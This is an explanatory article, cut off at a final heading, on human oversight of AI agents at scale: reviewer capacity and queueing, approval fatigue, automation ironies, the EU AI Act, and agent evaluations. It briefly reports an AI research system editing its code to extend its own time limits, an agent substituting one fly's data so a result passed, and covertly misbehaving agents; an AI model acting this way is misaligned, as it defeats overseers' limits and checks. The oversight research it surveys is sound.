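# Human oversight of AI systems running continuously and at scale in institutions

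## What human oversight of continuously running AI means

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to know what the system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. The task is older than AI, since pilots and plant operators have long supervised automatic machinery. It has become harder with the spread of AI agents, which are systems built on a large language model that take a goal in plain language, break it into steps and carry them out through software tools. An agent that misreads its instructions can delete a file or send a payment on its own, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it. Hospitals, banks, armed forces, government offices and software firms now run AI systems day and night, under rules that, at least formally, keep a person in control.

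Having a human overseer brings an institution some benefit even if the overseer achieves little. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. He added that this trust is misplaced if the human cannot oversee the system effectively.

### The components of oversight

*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's 2026 primer for the research institute Data & Society, divides effective oversight into four components. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of the system's capabilities, limits and typical failures. Observation means seeing and interpreting the system's work, including the intermediate steps and assumptions behind a result. Control is the power to direct that work, for instance by restricting the system's tools and data or forbidding certain actions. Intervention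 means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the system, or undoing its actions, before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the products that Passi and Singh examined, builders mostly supplied intervention and some control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Part of the reason is that a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has been doing. The person at the prompt may then become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for harm they had little ability to prevent.

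The primer draws on interviews and on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. That is a narrow base for claims about banks or armies, so the four components are best treated as a list of things to look for. One of the laboratory's cases shows why observation has to cover an agent's steps as well as its results. Researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the steps.

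### Where a person can act

A person can oversee an agent's work by setting limits beforehand, approving each action, watching and interrupting, or auditing afterwards. Passi and Singh treat approval as part of real-time monitoring, but the two are worth separating because they make different demands on attention. The agent waits for a person to approve an action, while a person who is watching has to keep up with the agent.

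Before an agent starts work, people can limit which folders it may open, how much it may spend and which actions it may take, and they can give it instructions on how to do the job. The limits hold only if the agent cannot change them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, it put time limits on the experiments, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits instead of making its experiments faster. Sparse instructions leave the agent to guess at the method, but complete ones can take so much work to write that little is gained by delegating.

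Approval gates give a person the most direct control, but they are the first form of oversight to become impractical as the volume of work grows. In a report on managing agent risks that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. They recommend requiring approval at selected points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Singapore's own governance framework, which they cite, lists four triggers: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Other options are batch review, in which a person checks many actions together, and help from a second AI system.

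Watching works best when the person knows which few signs to look for. In the fly laboratory, the lead researcher checked an analysis of walking by plotting the movements of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. But the plot could still look fine when an agent had moved data between a programming language that counts from 0 and another that counts from 1, leaving every label one video frame away from the movement it described.

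Audits can reveal how an error happened and stop it from being repeated, but they come too late to prevent the first one. Their main burden is the amount of reading they require. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain its actions is a poor substitute for reading the log, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

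The common "loop" labels describe a person's role in overseeing an AI system, but not how well the person performs it. A person *in the loop* approves each decision or completes part of the work. A person *on the loop* watches and can interrupt. When the system runs *out of the loop*, nobody does any of this while it works, and the only oversight is the limits set beforehand and the audit afterwards. Policy documents sometimes add a human *in command*, who answers for the deployment as a whole. Laux expects agents to move people from in the loop to on the loop, since agents act on their own recommendations.

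### Measuring control

Five measures make it possible to compare control across hospitals, software firms and battlefields.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions a person sees | Actions that reach a person before or while they take effect, out of all actions. Where the system sends selected actions to a reviewer, this is the escalation rate. | Whether the person examines them |
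| Time per decision | Time spent reviewing, divided by the number of decisions | Whether that is long enough for the case |
| Detection rate | Wrong or dangerous actions that reviewers catch, out of all those put before them | What happens to actions nobody reviews |
| Override rate | Recommendations that people change or reject, out of all they receive | Whether the changes were right |
| Time to notice and stop a fault | Time from the first wrong action until the system halts or someone corrects it | How much harm each minute does |

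Time per decision has to be compared with reviewer capacity, the number of decisions a person can check properly in a given time. When actions are chosen for review at random, the share of all errors caught is the share of actions reviewed multiplied by the share of errors reviewers catch among them. For example, reviewers who see 5 percent of actions and catch 80 percent of the errors among them catch 4 percent of all errors. Selecting the riskier actions for review raises that figure, and how much depends on how good the selection is.

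The figure that organisations can most easily produce is the approval rate, and on its own it proves nothing, because most requests may be sound. Let *e* be the share of requests that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of sound requests that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The approval rate is then

1 − [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

A reviewer who approves 99 percent of requests may be doing excellent work, may have approval fatigue (the decline in attention as one request follows another), or may be overseeing a system so reliable that there was little to catch. Suppose that 2 requests in every 100 are wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 98 percent, but so does a reviewer who rejects every fiftieth request without reading any, and who catches on average only one in fifty of the wrong ones. A reviewer who approves everything has a rate just two points higher. To tell these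 cases apart, an organisation needs independent knowledge of which requests were wrong. It can get this by planting known errors among the requests, or by having a second person carefully recheck a sample of the approvals.

### From the test bench to the night shift

Institutional use differs from a typical test in three ways. Many copies of the system run at once and without a break, so when one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. Agents hand work to one another, and an error can arise in the handover even when each agent does its own part correctly. The system is also built into records, payments or weapons that other work depends on, so its errors spread to that work.

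An invented example shows how this affects oversight. An insurer wants an agent to settle claims for car repairs. In testing, one copy works through 200 old claims whose correct settlements are known, and its payments go to a dummy account. A developer spends a 40-hour week checking the results, or 12 minutes per claim. The agent does well, so the insurer deploys forty copies, which settle 6,000 claims between eight in the evening and six in the morning, with two reviewers on duty. Different agents read the documents, check the policy, set the amount and release the money. In the morning, the insurer updates its fraud detection and financial reserves from the night's settlements.

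During testing, the developer's cap of €5,000 per payment was enough. When the system runs at night, the same cap permits up to €30 million in payments, because it applies to each claim and nobody thought to limit the total. Limits also become less suitable as conditions change. A rule written for ordinary collisions may work well on the test set but poorly in the week after a hailstorm.

Approval changes even more. If the two reviewers had to approve every claim, their 1,200 working minutes would leave 12 seconds for each, down from 12 minutes. So the insurer sends them only 5 percent, or 300 claims, which leaves four minutes for each. The other 5,700 go through without human review. The rule that picks the 300 therefore determines which mistakes the reviewers can catch. If it picks the claims about which the agent is least certain, they will never see the mistakes the agent makes with confidence.

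Suppose that at eleven at night a chain of garages starts using a new invoice layout, and the agent that reads documents counts the tax as a second repair. The fault affects one claim in 50. In a bench test of 200 claims, it would have spoiled four, and the developer would have corrected the agent and started again. In the overnight system, it causes 12 wrong payments an hour. The insurer makes about six wrong payments if an alarm leads someone to halt the system within half an hour, but 84 if nobody checks until six in the morning. The reviewer watching the payment agent may notice nothing odd, since that agent is correctly paying the amount it received. Halting the system can also cause errors, because if it stops between a payment and the entry that records it, the restarted system may pay the same claim twice.

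In testing, the developer compared each settlement with the known correct one, but no such list exists for last night's claims, so somebody has to work out the right amounts from the documents. If every claim left a log as long as the one about the presidents' birthplaces, a night's logs would total about 43 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 29 hours to read the logs of 60 claims, 1 percent of the total. Finding the 84 errors would not undo them, because the money has already gone out, the reserves are wrong, and the fraud system may have learned that these inflated bills are normal.

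### What European law requires

The most detailed general statute on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which deals with human oversight in Article 14. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people assigned to the task must be in a position, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

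- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely, or over-rely, on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

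The list comes close to the four components in Passi and Singh's primer, and the words "in a safe state" address the insurer's problem of the half-recorded payment. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of singling it out. One difficulty is that the law divides responsibilities between the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system), but both can contribute to the bias. The provider designs the screen and the deployer sets the workload, and both affect how readily a tired reviewer agrees with the system. The duty is also modest, since a person can be fully aware of the bias and still succumb to it.

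Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. For most other high-risk systems, a person on the loop could satisfy the article.

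Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who this person is. That is a little unfair, since Article 26 does list qualifications, but neither article sets a figure for any of the five measures. An organisation could give a qualified, named reviewer 12 seconds per claim without breaching any numerical limit in the text. The IAPP, a professional association, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It would look instead for a named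 reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, was open to public comment until 7 October 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave guidance on the requirements themselves for later. Under these guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on the system's purpose and area of use.

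None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment also relaxed a duty that already applies to all AI systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support that literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level.

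The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market before those dates unless their designs change significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so an insurer could keep installing new copies of an old system after the deadline without meeting Article 14. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their designs do not change.

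## What theory predicts about reviewers, speed and scale

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many people that takes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can partly answer this because actions awaiting approval form a queue for reviewers. Research on industrial automation and accidents adds reasons why reviewers may fail even when they have time. Most of this work predates AI agents, and the newer models are largely simulations, so the results are predictions that still need to be tested against real reviewers.

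### Waiting for a reviewer

A hypothetical company runs 200 agents around the clock. Each agent takes 500 actions a day, and the company's rules escalate 7.2 percent of them to human reviewers. That makes 7,200 requests a day, or 300 an hour. A reviewer spends an average of 30 seconds on each request, so three reviewers on duty can clear 360 an hour. Utilisation is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which people can do it, here 300/360, or 83 percent.

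The reviewers seem to have a sixth of their time to spare. But requests come unevenly and some take longer than others, so lines form even when capacity is sufficient on average. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling agents, applies a standard queueing formula to escalations. If *c* reviewers each handle *μ* requests an hour, and *λ* requests arrive an hour, the average wait is

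*W* = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*),

where *P* is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. At 300 requests an hour, *P* is 70 percent and the wait is 0.70/60 of an hour, or 42 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Escalation rate | Utilisation | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.2% | 83% | 42 seconds |
| 330 | 7.9% | 92% | 1 minute 42 seconds |
| 350 | 8.4% | 97% | 5 minutes 41 seconds |
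| 360 or more | 8.64% or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

Changing the rules to escalate 8.4 percent of actions instead of 7.2 percent makes the wait eight times as long. At 350 requests an hour, a fourth reviewer would raise spare capacity from 10 requests an hour to 130 and cut the average wait to about 13 seconds. Besanson therefore holds that an organisation cannot choose its escalation rules separately from its staffing.

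The acceptable wait depends on the action. In one of Besanson's examples, the system holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes, then denies it if nobody has decided. At 350 requests an hour, the average wait is within that limit, but by the same formula about 18 percent of requests would still be waiting when the time ran out. Denial is a safe default for a purchase, but less obviously so in a hospital, where failing to act can cause harm.

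The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. Copies of the same model tend to share errors, so a single fault could send a burst of requests and make the waits longer than the table shows. The formula also assumes that reviewers keep taking 30 seconds. If they respond to a growing line by cutting that to 20, three of them can clear 540 requests an hour and the line disappears. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a process in which an AI draft takes almost no human time to produce, but someone must check it, and errors that the check misses may come back later as rework. A short line is therefore poor evidence of adequate capacity unless time per decision has held steady and the detection rate has not fallen.

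One way to protect the 30 seconds for each review is to make the agents wait. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time, for example 100 hours a week, and proves that if demand keeps growing under such a cap, the share that people review must fall towards zero. The three reviewers in the example can review at most 8.64 percent of 100,000 daily actions. After the agents' work has doubled three times, that maximum falls to 1.08 percent.

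### One dangerous request in 720

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and, optimistically, that the company's rules escalate every dangerous action. Ten of the day's 7,200 requests are then dangerous, or one in 720. A reviewer who handles about 800 requests in an eight-hour shift would see roughly one dangerous request in that time. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.86 percent of the time.

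Even with much better rules, most alarms would be false, because safe actions are so much more common than unsafe ones. The company's rules flag about 7.2 percent of safe actions. If they flagged only 1 percent, reviewers would still get about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the ten real ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, that even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless.

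Rarity also affects how a sensible person reads the evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of trouble among many harmless details and interprets them in the light of prior beliefs and the perceived costs of error. In the standard theory, a reviewer who wants to keep expected costs down should block a request only if the evidence is at least

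719 × (cost of a needless block ÷ cost of a missed danger)

times as likely to appear with a dangerous request as with a safe one. If a miss is 50 times as costly as a needless block, the evidence must still be about 14 times as likely. A reviewer who lets a mildly suspicious request through may thus be reasoning correctly from experience, with no fatigue involved. Whether real reviewers adjust in this way is a matter for experiment.

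Defenders of selective review can reply that the company is escalating too much. Suppose a narrower rule sends reviewers 1,000 requests a day, including nine of the ten dangerous actions. They then have over four minutes for each request, up from 36 seconds at most. They will catch more dangerous actions under the narrower rule if the extra time raises their detection rate by more than a ninth. If the rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, for example, they catch about eight a day instead of five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites some evidence for this from a 2025 experiment on agents that misbehave covertly, in which targeted escalation detected about 15 percent more than blanket oversight at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Production work may differ, and the book also presents an escalation scheme of its own, but its author has not measured how much attention that scheme saves.

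Planting errors, which Reid and colleagues recommend for measuring detection, is another possible response because it also makes bad requests less rare. Planting 100 a day in the example would raise the share of bad requests to about one in 66 and take 50 minutes of the reviewers' combined 72 hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected to a similar idea decades ago, arguing that operators who see more failures will stop trusting the machine. Some distrust may be welcome at an approval gate, but reviewers could also learn to look only for the kinds of error their employer plants.

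### When more review catches less

So far a reviewer's reliability has depended on the time available. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes it depend on the number of requests already reviewed. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous request is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)],

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

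Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the tired reviewer approved it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, because it sends the reviewer more actions.

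| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass when all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, while escalating 64 percent lets through about 35. Once the reviewer is past capacity, each further request lowers the chance of catching each later one by two percentage points, until reliability reaches its floor. If ten dangerous requests are still to come, escalating one more request first can reduce the expected number caught among those ten by 0.2. In that case, escalating it helps only if the chance that it is both dangerous and caught is above 20 percent.

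Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The curve is also severe. At 100 requests an hour each, the invented company's reviewers would reach the floor after 39 minutes and catch one dangerous request in five for the rest of the shift, because the model allows no recovery. Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which uses a gentler curve. Its simulated expert improves while warming up, then declines, and recovers overnight. In one of the paper's example curves, accuracy starts at 90 percent, peaks at 100 and never drops below 70. If tired reviewers still caught 70 percent of dangerous requests, escalating nearly everything might well be the safest policy.

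The case for holding requests back therefore depends on real reviewers' performance declining steeply and on the score ranking dangerous actions near the top. The case may be stronger in ordinary use than in Turan's simulation, where two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. In a real workplace, low-scoring actions would mostly be safe, so skipping them would lose little.

Queueing theorists had reached related conclusions about human operators earlier. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) models tasks that lose value while they wait, such as camera feeds, and shows that the best policy has the operator drop some. *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue* (2009), by Savla and Frazzoli, models an operator whose speed depends on recent workload. It shows that holding each task back until that workload falls below a threshold keeps the queue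 stable at the highest possible arrival rate. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator who can rest, skip a task, or choose between a normal and a careful check. These mathematical results assume idealised operators. They don't settle what "dropping" a task means at an approval gate, where the company must either let the action run unreviewed or refuse it.

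### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A queueing model assumes that the reviewer knows the job. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, questioned that assumption for chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has only been monitoring may have neither when the plant behaves abnormally and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators who relied on the skills they already had, and that their successors would not have those skills.

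The watching itself is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" in plants that installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

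Not all of this applies to AI agents. An approval gate makes the agent wait, so the reviewer doesn't have to keep up with it in real time, but still has to keep up with the queue of requests. The half-hour limit was found in people who had almost nothing to look at, whereas a reviewer who gets 100 requests an hour has plenty to look at, though very little of it matters. Checking can also be much easier than doing the work, as it was for the researcher who plotted a fly's front legs to see whether they alternated, so the reviewer's task is impossible only where no such check exists.

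Experiments on automation partly support Bainbridge. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for this trade-off with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulator study had not properly tested the prediction. It remains unclear whether the trade-off applies to experienced staff doing complex work.

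Bainbridge's remedies included alarms, automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. These measures are compatible with selective review, but hands-on practice takes time. Half an hour of it per eight-hour shift would reduce the three reviewers' capacity from 360 requests an hour to about 338. Bainbridge thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have anything to do.

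### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

Even a skilled and alert reviewer can miss an accident that no single request reveals. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which he summarises in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. In a *tightly coupled* system, steps must follow in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even if rare.

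The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. Together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

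A gate that shows reviewers one action at a time is badly suited to this kind of accident, because they could judge every request correctly and still miss the combination. Reid and colleagues note that when agents hand work to one another, no single log holds all the reasoning behind a result. They propose giving reviewers finished pieces of work and measuring how accurately they can reconstruct what happened. Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need someone at the centre who can act at once, but only people close to the work can make sense of unexpected interactions. With a fleet of agents, the person who can stop them all may understand the individual cases least.

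The prediction applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and an institution can often choose how tightly its systems are coupled. For example, an insurer whose agents settle claims overnight can hold the payments until morning. According to a note by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality on Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1999), many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are tightly coupled. Perrow concedes that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl came from avoidable mistakes. He was also reassured that the computer failures of the year 2000 stayed isolated, which suggested that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

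Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow too pessimistic because the only safety measure he examines is redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, fitted inside a reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. By the same logic, an approval gate does the most good where a delay interrupts a chain of events, such as just before money leaves the company. Adding an approver at every step is a form of redundancy, which both Perrow and his critics trust only to a limited extent.

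### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task practise it less and become worse at judging it. They come to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests, and approval fatigue further reduces their attention.

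Their main addition to Bainbridge is a feedback loop through training. Developers often train models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond. If they count a tired reviewer's quick approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next review more superficial. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone examined the action.

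This is a position paper, and much of its evidence is indirect, coming from chatbot users, developers describing their own boredom, and an early study of brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. More direct evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. The argument also combines effects that depend on different conditions. Tiredness within a shift matters less if reviewers recover with rest. Skills decline over months only if reviewing replaces the underlying work, so a claims handler who settles some cases unaided may keep them. The training loop requires approvals to be used in training the model. A bank that runs a fixed model and doesn't share its approval records does not contribute to that loop, although the model it buys may have been shaped by other people's approvals.

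Reviewing could even make reviewers more skilled. Bainbridge held that working knowledge develops through use and feedback, and reviewers get both if they soon learn which of their approvals were mistakes. Few reviewers of routine requests are likely to learn this unless their employer arranges it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference shows that the task is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong or inspire misplaced trust, and that no interface makes up for an overlong session. A third objection is that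 better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of worn-out raters could make the problem worse.

Their remedies are largely compatible with selective review. They would save scarce expert attention for decisions that need judgement, and would use breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to keep reviewers alert. A reviewer who misses a planted error can be given a rest or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. They also propose that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which would protect independent judgement but take much longer than reading a request. If it took four minutes, the invented company's three reviewers could handle at most 1,080 requests a day. The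 company would have to cut its escalation rate from 7.2 percent to about 1 percent, and rely on its rules to find the ten dangerous actions among 100,000.

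## How laboratory tests of AI agents treat human control

To decide how many reviewers it needs, a company has to know how often its agents go wrong. Before deployment, much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, which mostly measure what an agent can do when nobody intervenes.

### The parts of an evaluation

In an evaluation, testers give an agent a bounded task. They write the instructions and prepare a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment containing the files and tools for the task. A program called a harness carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The run ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up its allotted time or steps, and a scoring rule compares the outcome with a known answer. The testers then reset the sandbox, so a mistake in one run does not affect the next.

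The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking skills in this way. Its *Incident Report* describes how an agent works through a simulated network on a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the data or does not.

Most evaluations test one agent at a time, and most have no overseer. The test harness runs every command without requiring approval. If the task involves a customer or a manager, a script or a second language model usually plays the part, and it answers immediately, does not tire and has no other requests waiting. Test results therefore rarely show how long human reviewers take per decision, how often they detect problems or how often they override the agent.

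Tests that leave out the human reviewer make agents look faster than they will be in practice. In the invented company with 200 agents, each agent sends 36 requests a day. If a request waits 42 seconds on average and then takes 30 seconds to review, each agent would spend about 43 minutes a day waiting for answers. Leaving out refusals is more serious. An agent whose action is blocked can stop, ask for help or look for another way, and a test that allows every action doesn't show which it will do.

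### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) summarises agents' abilities in a figure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates their times, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

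*P*(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An imaginary agent with a horizon of 16 hours and a *β* of 1 would complete half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and 80 percent of those that take four hours. By the same formula, it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. The 16-hour horizon would therefore badly mislead an institution that needs 99 percent reliability.

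The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in 40 minutes. A long horizon also does not show that an agent can run unattended for that long, which would have to be checked in usage records. The insurer's forty agents each settle 150 claims in a ten-hour night, at four minutes per claim. Their work may require a horizon of only minutes, but they must also keep working correctly all night, which a set of separate tasks does not test. The horizon also counts all failures the same, whether the agent gave up or paid the wrong garage.

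### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated the chance that a model gets a question right on one try, and the chance that it gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a family four times.

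The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 answers right for an average of only 86 percent of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92 percent. Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

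The second figure, for consistency, is relevant to a system that runs all day because the system repeats the same few kinds of work with different names, amounts and layouts. It measures the share of task types that a model completes without error on every try, and at 86 percent a model makes at least one error in sixteen tries on about one type in seven. Single-try accuracy is still the right basis for estimating how many errors to expect. Sixteen tries is also few compared with a night's work. If the insurer's system had a 99.9 percent chance of settling each claim correctly, and errors were independent, it would make six errors on an average night and have a night without errors about once in 400.

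About half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A constant error shows up on the first attempt if the test includes the right case. Intermittent errors are easier to miss, since one that occurs on a sixth of attempts would not appear in four test runs almost half the time. Testing a similar case also helps little, because failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its variants.

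Models from different companies sometimes failed on the same questions. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, although they made few mistakes on the other three. An institution that uses one company's model to check another's cannot assume that their errors are independent.

The results are also relevant to deciding which cases a system should send to people. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 39 percent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A rule that escalates only answers that express doubt would therefore have missed most of the failures. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so the rule's false-alarm rate is unknown.

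Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers, but people were most accurate on questions about pictures and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones. This favours giving human reviewers the photographs and leaving the arithmetic to software, though it does not show that reviewers would catch the errors. Individuals answered 91 percent of the final set's original questions correctly, but they worked at their own pace, typically taking about a minute. They had to find the answer themselves, whereas a reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

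These percentages do not estimate error rates at work. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the set is harder for models than routine tasks. They also gave the models no tools and asked for one answer at a time, so that the results would reflect the models alone. An agent with a calculator may avoid some of these errors, but it also takes many more steps, each of which could introduce new ones.

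### Tests that reached real people

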